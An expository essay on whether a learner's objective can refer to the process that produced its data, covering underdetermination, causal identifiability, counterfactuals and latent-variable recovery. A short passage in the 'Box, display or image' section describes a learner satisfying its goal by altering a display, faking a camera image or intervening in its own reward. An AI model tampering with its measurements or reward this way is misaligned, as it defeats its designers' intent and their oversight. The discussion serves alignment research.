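# How a learner's objective can refer to the process that produced its data

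## A process and the functions that fit its outputs

In machine learning, a program called a learner fits a rule to examples when the rule is hard to write down. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe a learner that takes a finite list of labelled items, such as papayas that somebody has tasted, and returns a prediction rule, or hypothesis, that gives a label for any further item. A hypothesis fits the examples when it reproduces their labels, exactly or closely enough.

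The labels a learner trains on come from a process, such as a person pressing a button, an instrument taking a reading or an author writing a page. A process is a part of the world that carries out a function, and it has a location, a history and parts that can break. A function is a rule from inputs to outputs, and it is the same rule whatever carries it out. Often only the function matters to the user. A program that sorts tasty papayas from bad ones is no worse for ignoring who tasted them. But someone who asks a machine to look after a particular patient, or to do what a particular adviser would recommend, means that patient or that adviser. The machine's objective, the condition its actions serve to bring about, should then concern the process, which is difficult because the learner receives only the recorded data.

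A closed box has a dial for entering a whole number and a display that shows the result. Someone enters 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the display shows 0, 1, 4 and 9. A camera films the display and sends the image to a learner. After these trials, nobody outside the box knows what it will show for other numbers (the extrapolation gap) or how it produces its results (the mechanism gap). The records also don't settle whether an objective built on them refers to the box, its display or the image of the display (the reference gap). These gaps are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

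### New inputs

The obvious hypothesis is x². The hypothesis x² + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) fits just as well, because at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 one of the four factors is zero, which makes the added term zero. At 4 the added term is 4·3·2·1 = 24, so the first hypothesis gives 16 and the second gives 40. Multiplying the added term by a constant keeps the fit to the four trials perfect, and the choice of constant can make the output at 4 any number. A constant of 1/24, for example, makes it 17.

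Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper did not buy six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry also distinguishes choices that the present evidence leaves open from choices that all possible evidence would leave open. The box's output at 4 is open only for the present, since anyone can enter 4 and look. But there will always be some larger number that nobody has tried.

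Even a long record of outputs may not reveal the full law of the process that produced them. In *Argument from Laws intermitting*, a chapter of an 1838 book, the inventor Charles Babbage asked the reader to imagine watching a calculating engine produce only square numbers for thousands of years. The next number is not a square, and after it the squares resume for good. The engine's maker had set it to do this from the start. Babbage, who was defending a view of miracles, maintained that such an engine was possible, and that the law the spectator had inferred was "not the full expression of the law by which the machine acts".

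Most people would still bet on 16, but the data alone do not justify the bet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a loose version of the no-free-lunch theorem: if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on average. A learner succeeds where its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to pick certain functions when data are scarce, suits the world.

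A simplicity prior can make the bias explicit by giving a hypothesis more initial weight the shorter the program that states it. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the best-known version, Solomonoff induction. Each program p of length |p| bits has weight 2^(−|p|), and the probability of a string x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is a equals the probability of x followed by a, divided by the probability of x. A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight and keeps that advantage if both fit the data. In any ordinary programming language, x² is shorter to write than its rival, so 16 is the better prediction.

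No computer can complete the full calculation, because it runs over infinitely many programs. The result also depends on which programming language is used to measure program length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a string of zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by ones. The plain zeros have the shorter program in Python, but one can devise a language in which they have the longer one, and the prior then favours a switch to ones. Defenders reply that all priors of this family converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. This is much less reassuring when the data are only four numbers than when the record is very long.

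### How the box does it

Now suppose the box returns the square of every whole number anyone could enter. Its mechanism, the arrangement of causes that actually produces the outputs, is still unknown. Given a number n, it might multiply n by itself, or it might add up the first n odd numbers, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 for n = 3.

Babbage designed machines of both sorts. *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, a memoir that Menabrea published in 1842 and Ada Lovelace translated and annotated, explains the earlier one, the Difference Engine, by showing how three dials can produce the squares. Dial A holds the current square, dial B the latest odd number, and dial C the constant 2, which is the step from each odd number to the next. When the dials read 9, 5 and 2, dial C moves B on by two, to 7, and B then moves A on by seven, to 16. The machine produces the squares without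 multiplying, whereas the later design, the Analytical Engine, multiplies directly.

Left undisturbed, the two machines agree on every square. If someone moves dial C from 2 to 3 just after the 9 appears, B goes to 8 and A to 17, and on the next round B goes to 11 and A to 28. The multiplying machine has no such dial. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and a full account of a mechanism also covers what would happen under interventions. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. Such models can still disagree about interventions, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that more observation of the same kind cannot remove this disagreement. A simplicity prior is of limited use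 here. It may give one of the two programs more weight at the outset, but every observation supports both equally, so the evidence never confirms or corrects that weighting.

Equivalence depends on what the observer records. The adding machine has to pass through all the smaller squares to reach the square of 1,000, so an observer with a stopwatch might be able to tell the two apart. Looking inside can show which function a machine computes, as well as how it works. By a general theorem that Menabrea gives, a difference machine for a polynomial with highest power m needs m + 1 dials. The rival hypothesis contains x to the fourth power, so it would need five. Someone who opened the box and found three dials, with no hidden contrivance of the kind Babbage described, would know that 4 gives 16 without trying it.

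Trained neural networks provide modern examples. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. It describes two algorithms, both of which represent each number as a point on a circle. One adds the two points' angles by multiplying the inputs. The other averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from the slice that contains it, a step that can be done with absolute values instead of multiplication. A follow-up, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that at a more abstract level both types of network use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem (a method for recovering a number from its remainders). So whether two devices share a mechanism depends partly on how detailed the description is.

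Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, while Newton derived them from a force. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, and its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed from one part of the data to another. They took this as evidence that the network's world model (its internal account of what exists and how it produces observations) was not Newtonian.

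In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got either account by changing how many past positions a network could use. When it could use the last 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off its internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. This comparison is less clean than the one with the dials, because the networks that could use more positions also predicted better and so did not compute quite the same function. Reading a quantity off a network's activity also doesn't show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues warn that when several quantities can be read off in this way, the method cannot show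 which one the network uses.

### Box, display or image

Suppose the learner has the correct function and the correct mechanism, and its world model contains the box, the display, the camera and the stored image, each causing the next. A designer gives the learner the objective of obtaining a 16 and uses examples from the camera to show what that means. The objective could be that the box computes 16, that the display stands at 16, or that the image shows 16. These ordinarily happen together, but a learner that can act could turn the display to 16 directly, without the box computing it, or hold a photograph of a 16 in front of the lens, so that only the image shows 16.

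The box's result and the display can also differ without tampering. If the display has room for only two digits, it shows the correct square for inputs from 0 to 9, but at 10 the box computes 100 and the display shows 00. Someone who can inspect both can learn what each does at 10 by running the trial, but the trial does not establish whether the designer's word "output" referred to the 100 or the 00. A correct world model does not by itself settle what the designer meant by the record.

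The entry *identify causal goals* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on directing AI systems, illustrates the same gap with strawberries. A teacher shows a machine objects that are or are not strawberries, but the machine receives only pixels from a webcam. If its goal concerned the pixels, it might put a picture in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), adds a person who presses a button to label each object. This introduces further candidates for what the labels refer to, and these fit even the occasional mistaken label. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, studied a formal, idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and found that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a reward because something in the world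 pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

Choosing between the box, the display and the image means choosing a point along one causal chain. Another choice is among copies, where the distinction between types and tokens applies. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* traces this distinction to C. S. Peirce, who noted in 1906 that a page may contain about twenty instances of "the" although English has only one such word. The instances are tokens and the word is their type. Similarly, three Honda Civics are three tokens of one type of car.

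The workshop could build a second box from the same drawings. It would return the same squares, have the same dials, and respond in the same way if someone moved them. A token process is one particular process at one place and time, such as the box on this table or this person's brain. A kind of process includes every process that works the same way, so the two boxes are different tokens of one kind. The list 0, 1, 4, 9 came from only one of them, but nobody could tell which from the list alone.

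### What an objective may need

Some objectives concern the state of a token process, such as keeping this person well or keeping this box in working order. The reference gap has to close completely for these objectives. An objective that refers only to the display or the image has the wrong target, and so does one that accepts the twin instead, because oiling the second box does nothing for the first. *The Pointers Problem* illustrates why a person's recorded judgements cannot stand in for the state of the world. A machine shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, and a genocide is taking place in one of them. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they prefer the one without the genocide.

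The machine must also close the mechanism gap, at least for the parts its own actions affect. Someone maintaining the adding machine, for example, needs to know that dial C must stay at 2. The extrapolation gap matters much less. A mechanic can keep a calculator running without knowing the square of 12, although a carer needs to know how a patient will respond to a treatment.

Other objectives concern what a process would output on inputs it has not received, such as doing what this person would advise or using whatever number the box would return for 12. These objectives require closing the extrapolation gap for every input that will matter. The mechanism gap can stay open if the question concerns the process as it is, but not if it concerns an altered process, such as what the adviser would recommend if she were less tired or less afraid. Part of the reference gap also remains, since someone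 must decide between the 100 and the 00, or between the adviser's judgement and the words she would type, including any slips. But it matters less which particular box or adviser is meant, because either box will do for the square of 12, and a perfect copy of the adviser would presumably give the same advice.

Many things are consistent with the same record, so what could make an objective refer to one particular process, or to what that process would have produced? Three bodies of work bear on this question. Causal inference studies how far observations and experiments can reveal the mechanism behind the data. Philosophers of language and mind have asked what makes a name or a thought refer to one thing and not another, and some answer that it refers to whatever has the right causal relation to its use. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have tried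 to write such a relation into a machine's objective. They use a pointer, which specifies a thing by its relation to something available, without describing its contents, such as "whatever process produced these images" or "whoever typed this text".

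## What observations and experiments reveal about causal structure

Causal inference describes a mechanism with equations that work in only one direction. In Babbage's adding machine, one equation fixes dial C, a second adds C to B, and a third adds B to A, so turning B by hand changes A but not C.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) build a structural causal model from four parts: observed variables, background variables whose values come from outside the model, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable's value from background variables and from other observed variables, called the variable's parents. All the chance in the model comes from the probability distribution. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children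 gives the causal graph. An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of question we can answer with such a model, and Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. At the first level, an observer sees that 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. The second level concerns interventions. If everybody had to take the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody could take it. The drug does harm on average, and treated patients do better only because doctors pick the ones it helps.

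The third level concerns what would have happened in past cases if something had been different. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. To get this figure, one finds the values of the background variables that fit what happened (no drug, then death), changes the equation for treatment so that the patient gets the drug, and recomputes survival with those same values.

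### Two models with one distribution

Anyone with the full model can answer all of these questions, but a learner has only data. Let X follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N is independent normal noise with variance 0.36. The variance of Y is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In the reverse model, Y is standard normal and X = 0.8Y plus independent normal noise with variance 0.36, which gives the same variances and covariance. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models are observationally equivalent.

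If we observe that X is 2, we should expect Y to be about 1.6, whichever model is true. But if we set X to 2, the mean of Y is 1.6 in the first model and 0 in the second, where X does not appear in the equation for Y. Any linear model with normal noise can be reversed without changing the distribution of the observations. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula, in which a slope φ becomes φ·var(X) / (φ²·var(X) + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

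Observing a third variable can help distinguish causal structures. In a chain, a fire causes smoke and the smoke sets off an alarm. In a fork, smoke sets off two alarms. In both graphs, the outer variables are statistically dependent but become independent once the amount of smoke is known. In a collider, two arrows point into the middle variable, as when either a fire or a battery test can set off an alarm. The outer variables are independent until the middle one is known, and then they become dependent. For example, if the alarm rang, a fire is more likely if nobody was testing it than if somebody was.

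Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a graphical test for equivalence in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. As Peters and colleagues state it, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. So a chain, the same chain reversed and a fork are all equivalent, but a collider is not equivalent to any of them. Two variables cannot form a collider, so independence tests never reveal the direction of a link between them.

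Equivalent graphs can imply very different effects for the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues take a chain X → Z → Y of binary variables in which each step occasionally flips the value, and construct a reversed chain with the same observational distribution. If each step flips the value with probability 0.1, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

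Inferring even part of the graph from independences requires an assumption called faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. A thermostat can violate this assumption. Cold weather cools a house directly but also makes the heating run, which warms it, so the weather and the indoor temperature may look unrelated. Peters and colleagues work through a case in which two such paths cancel exactly and produce the same distribution as a collider.

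### What can reveal the direction

The two models in the two-variable example fit equally well only because the variables are normally distributed. Suppose X and N keep the same variances but are uniform, with X equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.73 and 1.73, and N anywhere between −1.04 and 1.04. For every value of X, Y still varies over a range of the same width. But when Y is 0, X can be anything from −1.30 to 1.30, and when Y has its largest value, 2.42, X must be 1.73. So X cannot equal a multiple of Y plus noise independent of Y, and only the first model fits.

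Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, proved that this works for any number of variables, and called the model LiNGAM. For two variables, the result follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of the same independent quantities are independent of each other, every quantity that appears in both sums has a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Fitting the reverse model leaves the residual X − 0.8Y, which equals 0.36X − 0.8N, while Y is 0.8X + N. Both sums contain X and N, so they can be independent only if X and N are both normal. The sums are uncorrelated whether or not X and N are normal, so a test of correlation cannot find the direction but a test of full independence can, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains.

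With more variables, each observed variable is a weighted sum of the noise terms. Independent component analysis recovers the weights, though not the order or scale of the noise terms. The absence of causal loops then makes it possible to match each noise term to its variable. The method assumes linear relations, non-normal noise and no unobserved common causes. If the noise is close to normal, the asymmetry is too weak to detect in a limited sample. If the relations are nonlinear or a common cause is unobserved, the method can return a wrong graph. Shimizu and colleagues add that tests can detect some violations of these assumptions, but only controlled experiments can verify a causal model.

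Curved relations can also help show which variable is the cause. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) considers models of the form Y = f(X) + N, where f can be almost any function and the noise N is independent of X. The paper proves that, for a given f and noise distribution and under mild conditions, the distributions of X that also permit a reverse model of this form, with Y as the cause, lie in a three-dimensional space. The space of all distributions has infinitely many dimensions. If X and N are both normal, a reverse model exists only when f is a straight line. Reverse models exist in some other cases too. For example, a curved one fits perfectly when X and N both follow the Gumbel distribution (a skewed curve) and f(x) = −x.

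In practice, researchers fit a curve in each direction and test whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. For the Old Faithful geyser, Hoyer and colleagues got a p-value of 0.5 for the model in which the length of an eruption affects the wait for the next one, and 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the reverse, so they rejected the reverse. When they paired each wait with the eruption after it, they rejected both directions. For 349 German weather stations, the model in which altitude affects temperature had a p-value of 0.017, against 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. The correct direction did better, but it would have failed at the 2% threshold they used in their simulations. Noise in real data is seldom exactly additive, and a method that rejects models for small departures from additivity may also reject the correct one.

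Even when the relationship is linear and the noise is normal, one can identify the causal direction by assuming that all the noise terms have the same variance. If X has variance 1 and Y = 0.8X plus noise of variance 1, the reverse model, in which Y causes X, needs a noise variance of 1.64 for Y and about 0.61 for X, so the assumption rules it out. But measuring Y in different units would change its noise variance, and Peters and colleagues warn that the assumption therefore makes no sense in many applications.

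An experiment needs none of these assumptions about noise. In the worked example, one sets X to 2 repeatedly and checks whether Y averages 1.6 or 0. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, to find all the causal relations among N variables if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. For 16 variables, the bound is 5 experiments, or 15 if each can randomise only one variable. The result assumes no unobserved variables, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample.

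Experiments also rely on the experimenter changing only the intended variable, which is hard to guarantee for a person's traits. Peters and colleagues observe that people would mostly agree on how to randomise a medical treatment, but probably not on how to randomise a person's tolerance, because it is unclear whether other parts of the personality should change with it.

Records from several environments, such as two hospitals or two periods, can sometimes serve as something like an experiment. Suppose the first model in the worked example is true, and in a second environment the variance of X is 4 instead of 1. Fitting Y on X still gives a slope of 0.8, but fitting X on Y now gives about 1.10 instead of 0.8. The relation from cause to effect stays the same because the change of environment affected X but not the equation for Y. Bareinboim and colleagues include this invariance in their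 definition of a causal graph, which requires that a variable, given its parents, behave the same way whatever interventions take place elsewhere.

The change of environment can be added to the graph as a variable E with an arrow into X. Observations can then distinguish the chain E → X → Y, where X causes Y, from the collider E → X ← Y, where Y causes X. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) uses this method to work out which graphs remain indistinguishable after a given set of interventions. The inference fails if the environment also changes how Y responds to X. A suitable change in both equations could keep the slope of X on Y constant and make the wrong direction look invariant. The inference also fails when the environments hardly differ, since both slopes then stay the same.

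### Results on real data

These theorems assume unlimited data from a process of the right form. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods by F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found (1 is perfect). From observations alone, the neural network from *FoundCause* (2026) scored highest on data from 1,000 artificial models, with 0.62. It scored 0.21 on 13 real datasets, where the best method scored 0.39. On the seven real datasets that include interventions, the best score was 0.46.

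*TabCausal* (2026) reports tests on the same 13 datasets, using observations alone. A control that puts the variables in random order and fits each one on those before it scored 0.24. The PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests, scored 0.18, and LiNGAM scored 0.13. LiNGAM did best on another measure, the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the reference graph. It averaged 24, against 60 for the control. A method can do well on this measure by proposing few arrows.

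Some of the error may lie in the reference graphs, which come from experts or earlier experiments and have not been independently verified. A shortage of data does not seem to be the main obstacle. On artificial models with 30 variables, Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 samples, and that scores levelled off after about 2,000. Interventions helped some methods and not others. The score of one method, which uses tests of independence and invariance, fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when each experimental sample changed several variables at once, probably because the method had too few samples for each intervention. The networks are trained on artificial models, so a high score on artificial data may partly reflect similarity between the training and test models.

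### What would have happened in this case

Suppose all this succeeds and a researcher knows the result of every possible experiment on X. Let U be a fair coin that nobody sees, and let something unrelated to U, such as a second coin, determine whether X is 0 or 1. One model has Y = U, and the other has Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they are the same.

| Hidden coin U | Y = U, if X is 0 | Y = U, if X is 1 | Y = X xor U, if X is 0 | Y = X xor U, if X is 1 |
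|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so Y is a fair coin whatever value X has, whether X was observed or set by an experimenter. The two models therefore agree on every observation and on every experiment on X. Suppose that in one case X was 1 and Y was 0. Under the first model, U must have been 0, and Y would still have been 0 if X had been 0. Under the second, U must have been 1, and Y would have been 1 if X had been 0. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same pair of models, with the faces of the coin relabelled, for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment was fatal. A trial with any number of patients can only estimate the columns of the table. Whether the treatment caused a patient's death depends on both entries in a row, and each patient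 reveals only one of them.

The two models have different graphs, since X affects Y only in the second, but knowing the graph would not be enough to predict counterfactuals. Suppose the model Y = 0.8X + N is altered only so that N is subtracted instead of added whenever X is above 1.5. Because N is normal and symmetric around zero, every experiment gives the same distribution of results in both models. If X was 1 and Y was 1.3, then N was 0.5, and had X been 2, Y would have been 2.1 in the original model and 1.1 in the altered one. Peters and colleagues give another pair of this kind, and although they assume additive noise to find the graph, they do not claim to predict counterfactuals. The data do not determine which disturbance at X = 2 counts as the same one that occurred at X = 1. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) formalizes this by showing that two models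 can agree on counterfactuals only if their hidden disturbances correspond one to one.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that such cases are typical. It covers models without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values. For a given model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the given model on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. Models that match on all third-level facts are treated as a single point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities. The points at which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of a collapse.

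The result is stronger for the first two levels, because the second never collapses to the first. If the observed variables depend on each other, one can always build a rival model in which a single background variable causes all of them and none affects another. The proof separates the second and third levels by taking two settings of the background variables that lead to different responses and swapping the responses in a small share of cases, in a way that keeps all experimental averages the same.

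A set of measure zero can still contain familiar models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that, with finitely many variables, the third level collapses to the second in any fully deterministic model. The squaring box is such a model. If entering 12 always gives 144, then entering 12 would also have given 144 on the occasion when somebody entered 11. The theorem still allows causal inference from weaker data, but the inference needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a known graph or additive noise.

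### What a particular person would have answered

Suppose a machine must act on the answer an adviser would have given yesterday if someone had worded the question differently. Her answer depends on her state of mind at the time and perhaps on the wording. Over many occasions, she says yes half the time under either wording. Yesterday she heard the first wording and said no. The wording may make no difference to her, in which case she would have said no to the second as well. Or the second wording may reverse the answer she would give in any given state of mind, in which case she would have said yes. Her past answers fit both accounts, and so would the results of any trial that varied the wording. Asking her again today would not help, because her state of mind has changed and she remembers the first question.

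Experiments narrow the possibilities more when the answers to each wording are lopsided. If she says yes to the first wording 90% of the time and to the second only 10% of the time, then on at least 80% of occasions she would say yes to the first and no to the second. So when she has said yes to the first, the chance that she would have said no to the second is at least 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

A more elaborate kind of experiment can also answer some third-level questions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), drawing on work by Raghavan and Bareinboim, considers mechanisms that receive their information through something an experimenter can alter. If the adviser learns a client's age only from a file, a researcher can note the true age and put a random one in the file. This shows what the adviser would have advised clients who are really 70 if she had believed they were 40. But once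 she has advised a client based on the true age, the experiment cannot show what she would have advised that client, in the same state of mind, if the file had given a different age. She would have to make the judgement twice from the same starting point.

A designer could change the objective to the probability that she says yes if someone gives her the second wording. Trials can answer this second-level question if the occasions are comparable. In the evenly split case, though, the answer is 50%, which doesn't help the machine work out what she would have said yesterday. The other option is to measure more of her state of mind, so that less of what determines her answer is left unmeasured. If her measured state fully determined her answer, she would be like the squaring box, and a model of how she answers in each state would be enough to work out what she would have said. But those measurements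 would have to come from inside the process, and a record of her answers does not contain them.

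## When the causes are hidden

Most records, like the adviser's answers, leave out most of what produced them. A model can still represent the missing causes as latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. The model is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind would single it out, either exactly or up to a stated relabelling of its variables.

Suppose the adviser gives every client two scores, A and B. Two hidden quantities determine both scores: M, her judgement of the merit of the client's plan, and L, how much she likes the client. A machine's objective is to favour plans that she judges to have merit, so the objective refers to M. The machine has an unlimited supply of score pairs, but no record of M or L.

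### Rotating two hidden causes

Let M and L be independent standard normal variables, with A = 2M + L and B = M + 2L. The scores A and B each have variance 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4. Now let V = 0.8M + 0.6L and W = −0.6M + 0.8L, which rotates the M and L axes by about 37 degrees. V and W each have variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V and W are independent standard normal variables, like M and L.

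Solving for the original quantities gives M = 0.8V − 0.6W and L = 0.6V + 0.8W. Substituting these into the equations for the scores gives A = 2.2V − 0.4W and B = 2V + W. The variances are again 5 and the covariance is 4.4 − 0.4 = 4, so a model with V and W as the hidden causes is observationally equivalent to the true one. Rotating by any other angle would also give an equivalent model.

A machine that only predicts scores can use either model. But suppose one client's plan has merit 1 and the adviser neither likes nor dislikes the client, so V is 0.8. Another client's plan has merit 0, but she likes that client a lot (L = 2), so V is 1.2. A machine that treated V as her judgement of merit would favour the second client, whose plan is worse.

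The normal distribution is the problem here, as it was with cause and effect. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) describes Comon's classical framework for linear mixtures, which requires the sources to be independent and at most one of them to be normal. Under these conditions, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules out the rotated models, and independent component analysis recovers the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

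This remedy fails if the scores may be any smooth, invertible function of the sources. One can replace each value of a source with its percentile, then with the value at that percentile of a normal distribution. The sources are now normal, so they stay independent under any rotation, and a suitable choice of the unknown function undoes both steps. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established the general result in 1999. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that without additional structure there are infinitely many solutions with independent components.

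Independent components can be constructed even where no independent sources exist. For example, one component can be the percentile of a client's score A, and the other the percentile of the client's score B among clients with the same A. Whatever A is, the second component is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the two are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that such components need not be meaningfully related to the true sources. The independence of the components a learner finds is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they are the causes.

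### Data that narrow the choice

With an unknown nonlinear function, a learner can at best recover each source separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling of each one. If M and L are independent, so are any function of M alone and any function of L alone.

One remedy is an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of each observation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes the usual assumption that the sources are independent once the auxiliary variable is known. Suppose that in the adviser's second year the plans vary more in quality, so that M has variance 4 while L still has variance 1. The covariance of V and W in that year is −0.48·4 + 0.48·1 = −1.44, so they are no longer independent and the rotated model fails. If both variances had quadrupled, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the second year would not have ruled out the rotated model.

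For nonlinear mixtures, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved in 2019 that n sources are identifiable if the auxiliary variable takes at least 2n + 1 values that change the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways. The learner recovers the sources up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one.

Hidden variables may also cause one another. If the adviser warms to clients who bring good plans, L depends on M, and a search for independent sources will not find L. Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables together with the causal arrows between them, often using interventions on the hidden variables. For example, a colleague might introduce clients in a way that makes the adviser's liking for them random, regardless of the quality of their plans. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2023 that two different interventions on each hidden variable are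 enough to recover the variables up to order and invertible rescaling, and the causal graph up to the matching relabeling. The learner needs a record of which experiments changed the same variable, but not of which variable they changed. In practice, changing only one of a person's traits is even harder when nobody can observe that trait.

Comparing classes can also separate hidden variables. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, give the example of sea animals. Pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". By comparing the two classes, a learner can recover "predator" and "sleek body" in a form that does not vary with "ocean" or "shell", but may still mix the first two with each other. If the classes differ enough in which concepts they involve, the learner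 can recover every class-dependent concept separately, up to order and invertible rescaling. Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, need a further condition.

These theorems have their own assumptions, one of which is that the concepts are independent of each other given the class. Zheng and colleagues give the example of wings and feathers, which go together across animals but may be independent among birds. The learner's model must also use no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does, and the class must affect its concepts in sufficiently varied ways.

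### When the relabelling matters

Reordering or rescaling a learner's hidden variables does not change its predictions, because the function from those variables to the data changes to compensate. But it can change the meaning of an objective that names one of those variables. If the order is unknown, "increase the first variable" might mean increasing the adviser's liking for a client. If the sign is unknown, it might mean choosing the plans she thinks worst.

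A rescaling that preserves order and sign can still change a decision. Suppose one plan is certain to have merit 1, while another has merit 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The first is better on average, since the second averages only 0.9. But if the learner has recovered the cube of merit, the first plan still scores 1 while the second averages about 2.9, so the learner picks the second.

If the adviser stated her judgement of merit for a few clients, those labels could settle the order and the sign. Recovering the whole scale would require labels across its range, and the machine would have to assume that the labels accurately reflect her judgement. Some researchers instead look for natural latents, which are hidden variables that different good models of the same data would have to share.

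Even a relabelling that preserves all the information can make a learner fail in practice. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained a system called LeWM to predict the motion of a simulated cart with a pole attached. They passed the true positions and velocities through layers of an invertible function before giving them to the system. A planner using the learned model could still swing the pole upright with one layer, but not with two or three.

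### Networks that predict orbits

Training a network selects one of the many internal arrangements that would fit its data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture. People bred some of them over many generations by choosing images they liked, while gradient descent, the usual training method, produced the others. The bred networks were tidier inside, and changing a single weight could alter one meaningful feature of the picture. In the networks trained by gradient descent, information about a single feature tended to be split up and mixed with unrelated information. The comparison covers only a few pictures and very small networks, and the idea that large models have the same defect is still a hypothesis.

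Vafa and colleagues trained a much larger network, with 109 million parameters, on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming a planet stays where it is. The sequences contained positions but no masses or forces.

In the first test for Newton's law, the researchers trained the model further on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. In a second test, the model learned the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, gave a different law for each of five samples of the model's answers, and three of these laws did not contain distance. A simple method that predicted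 the force from the most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to Newton's law in all five samples.

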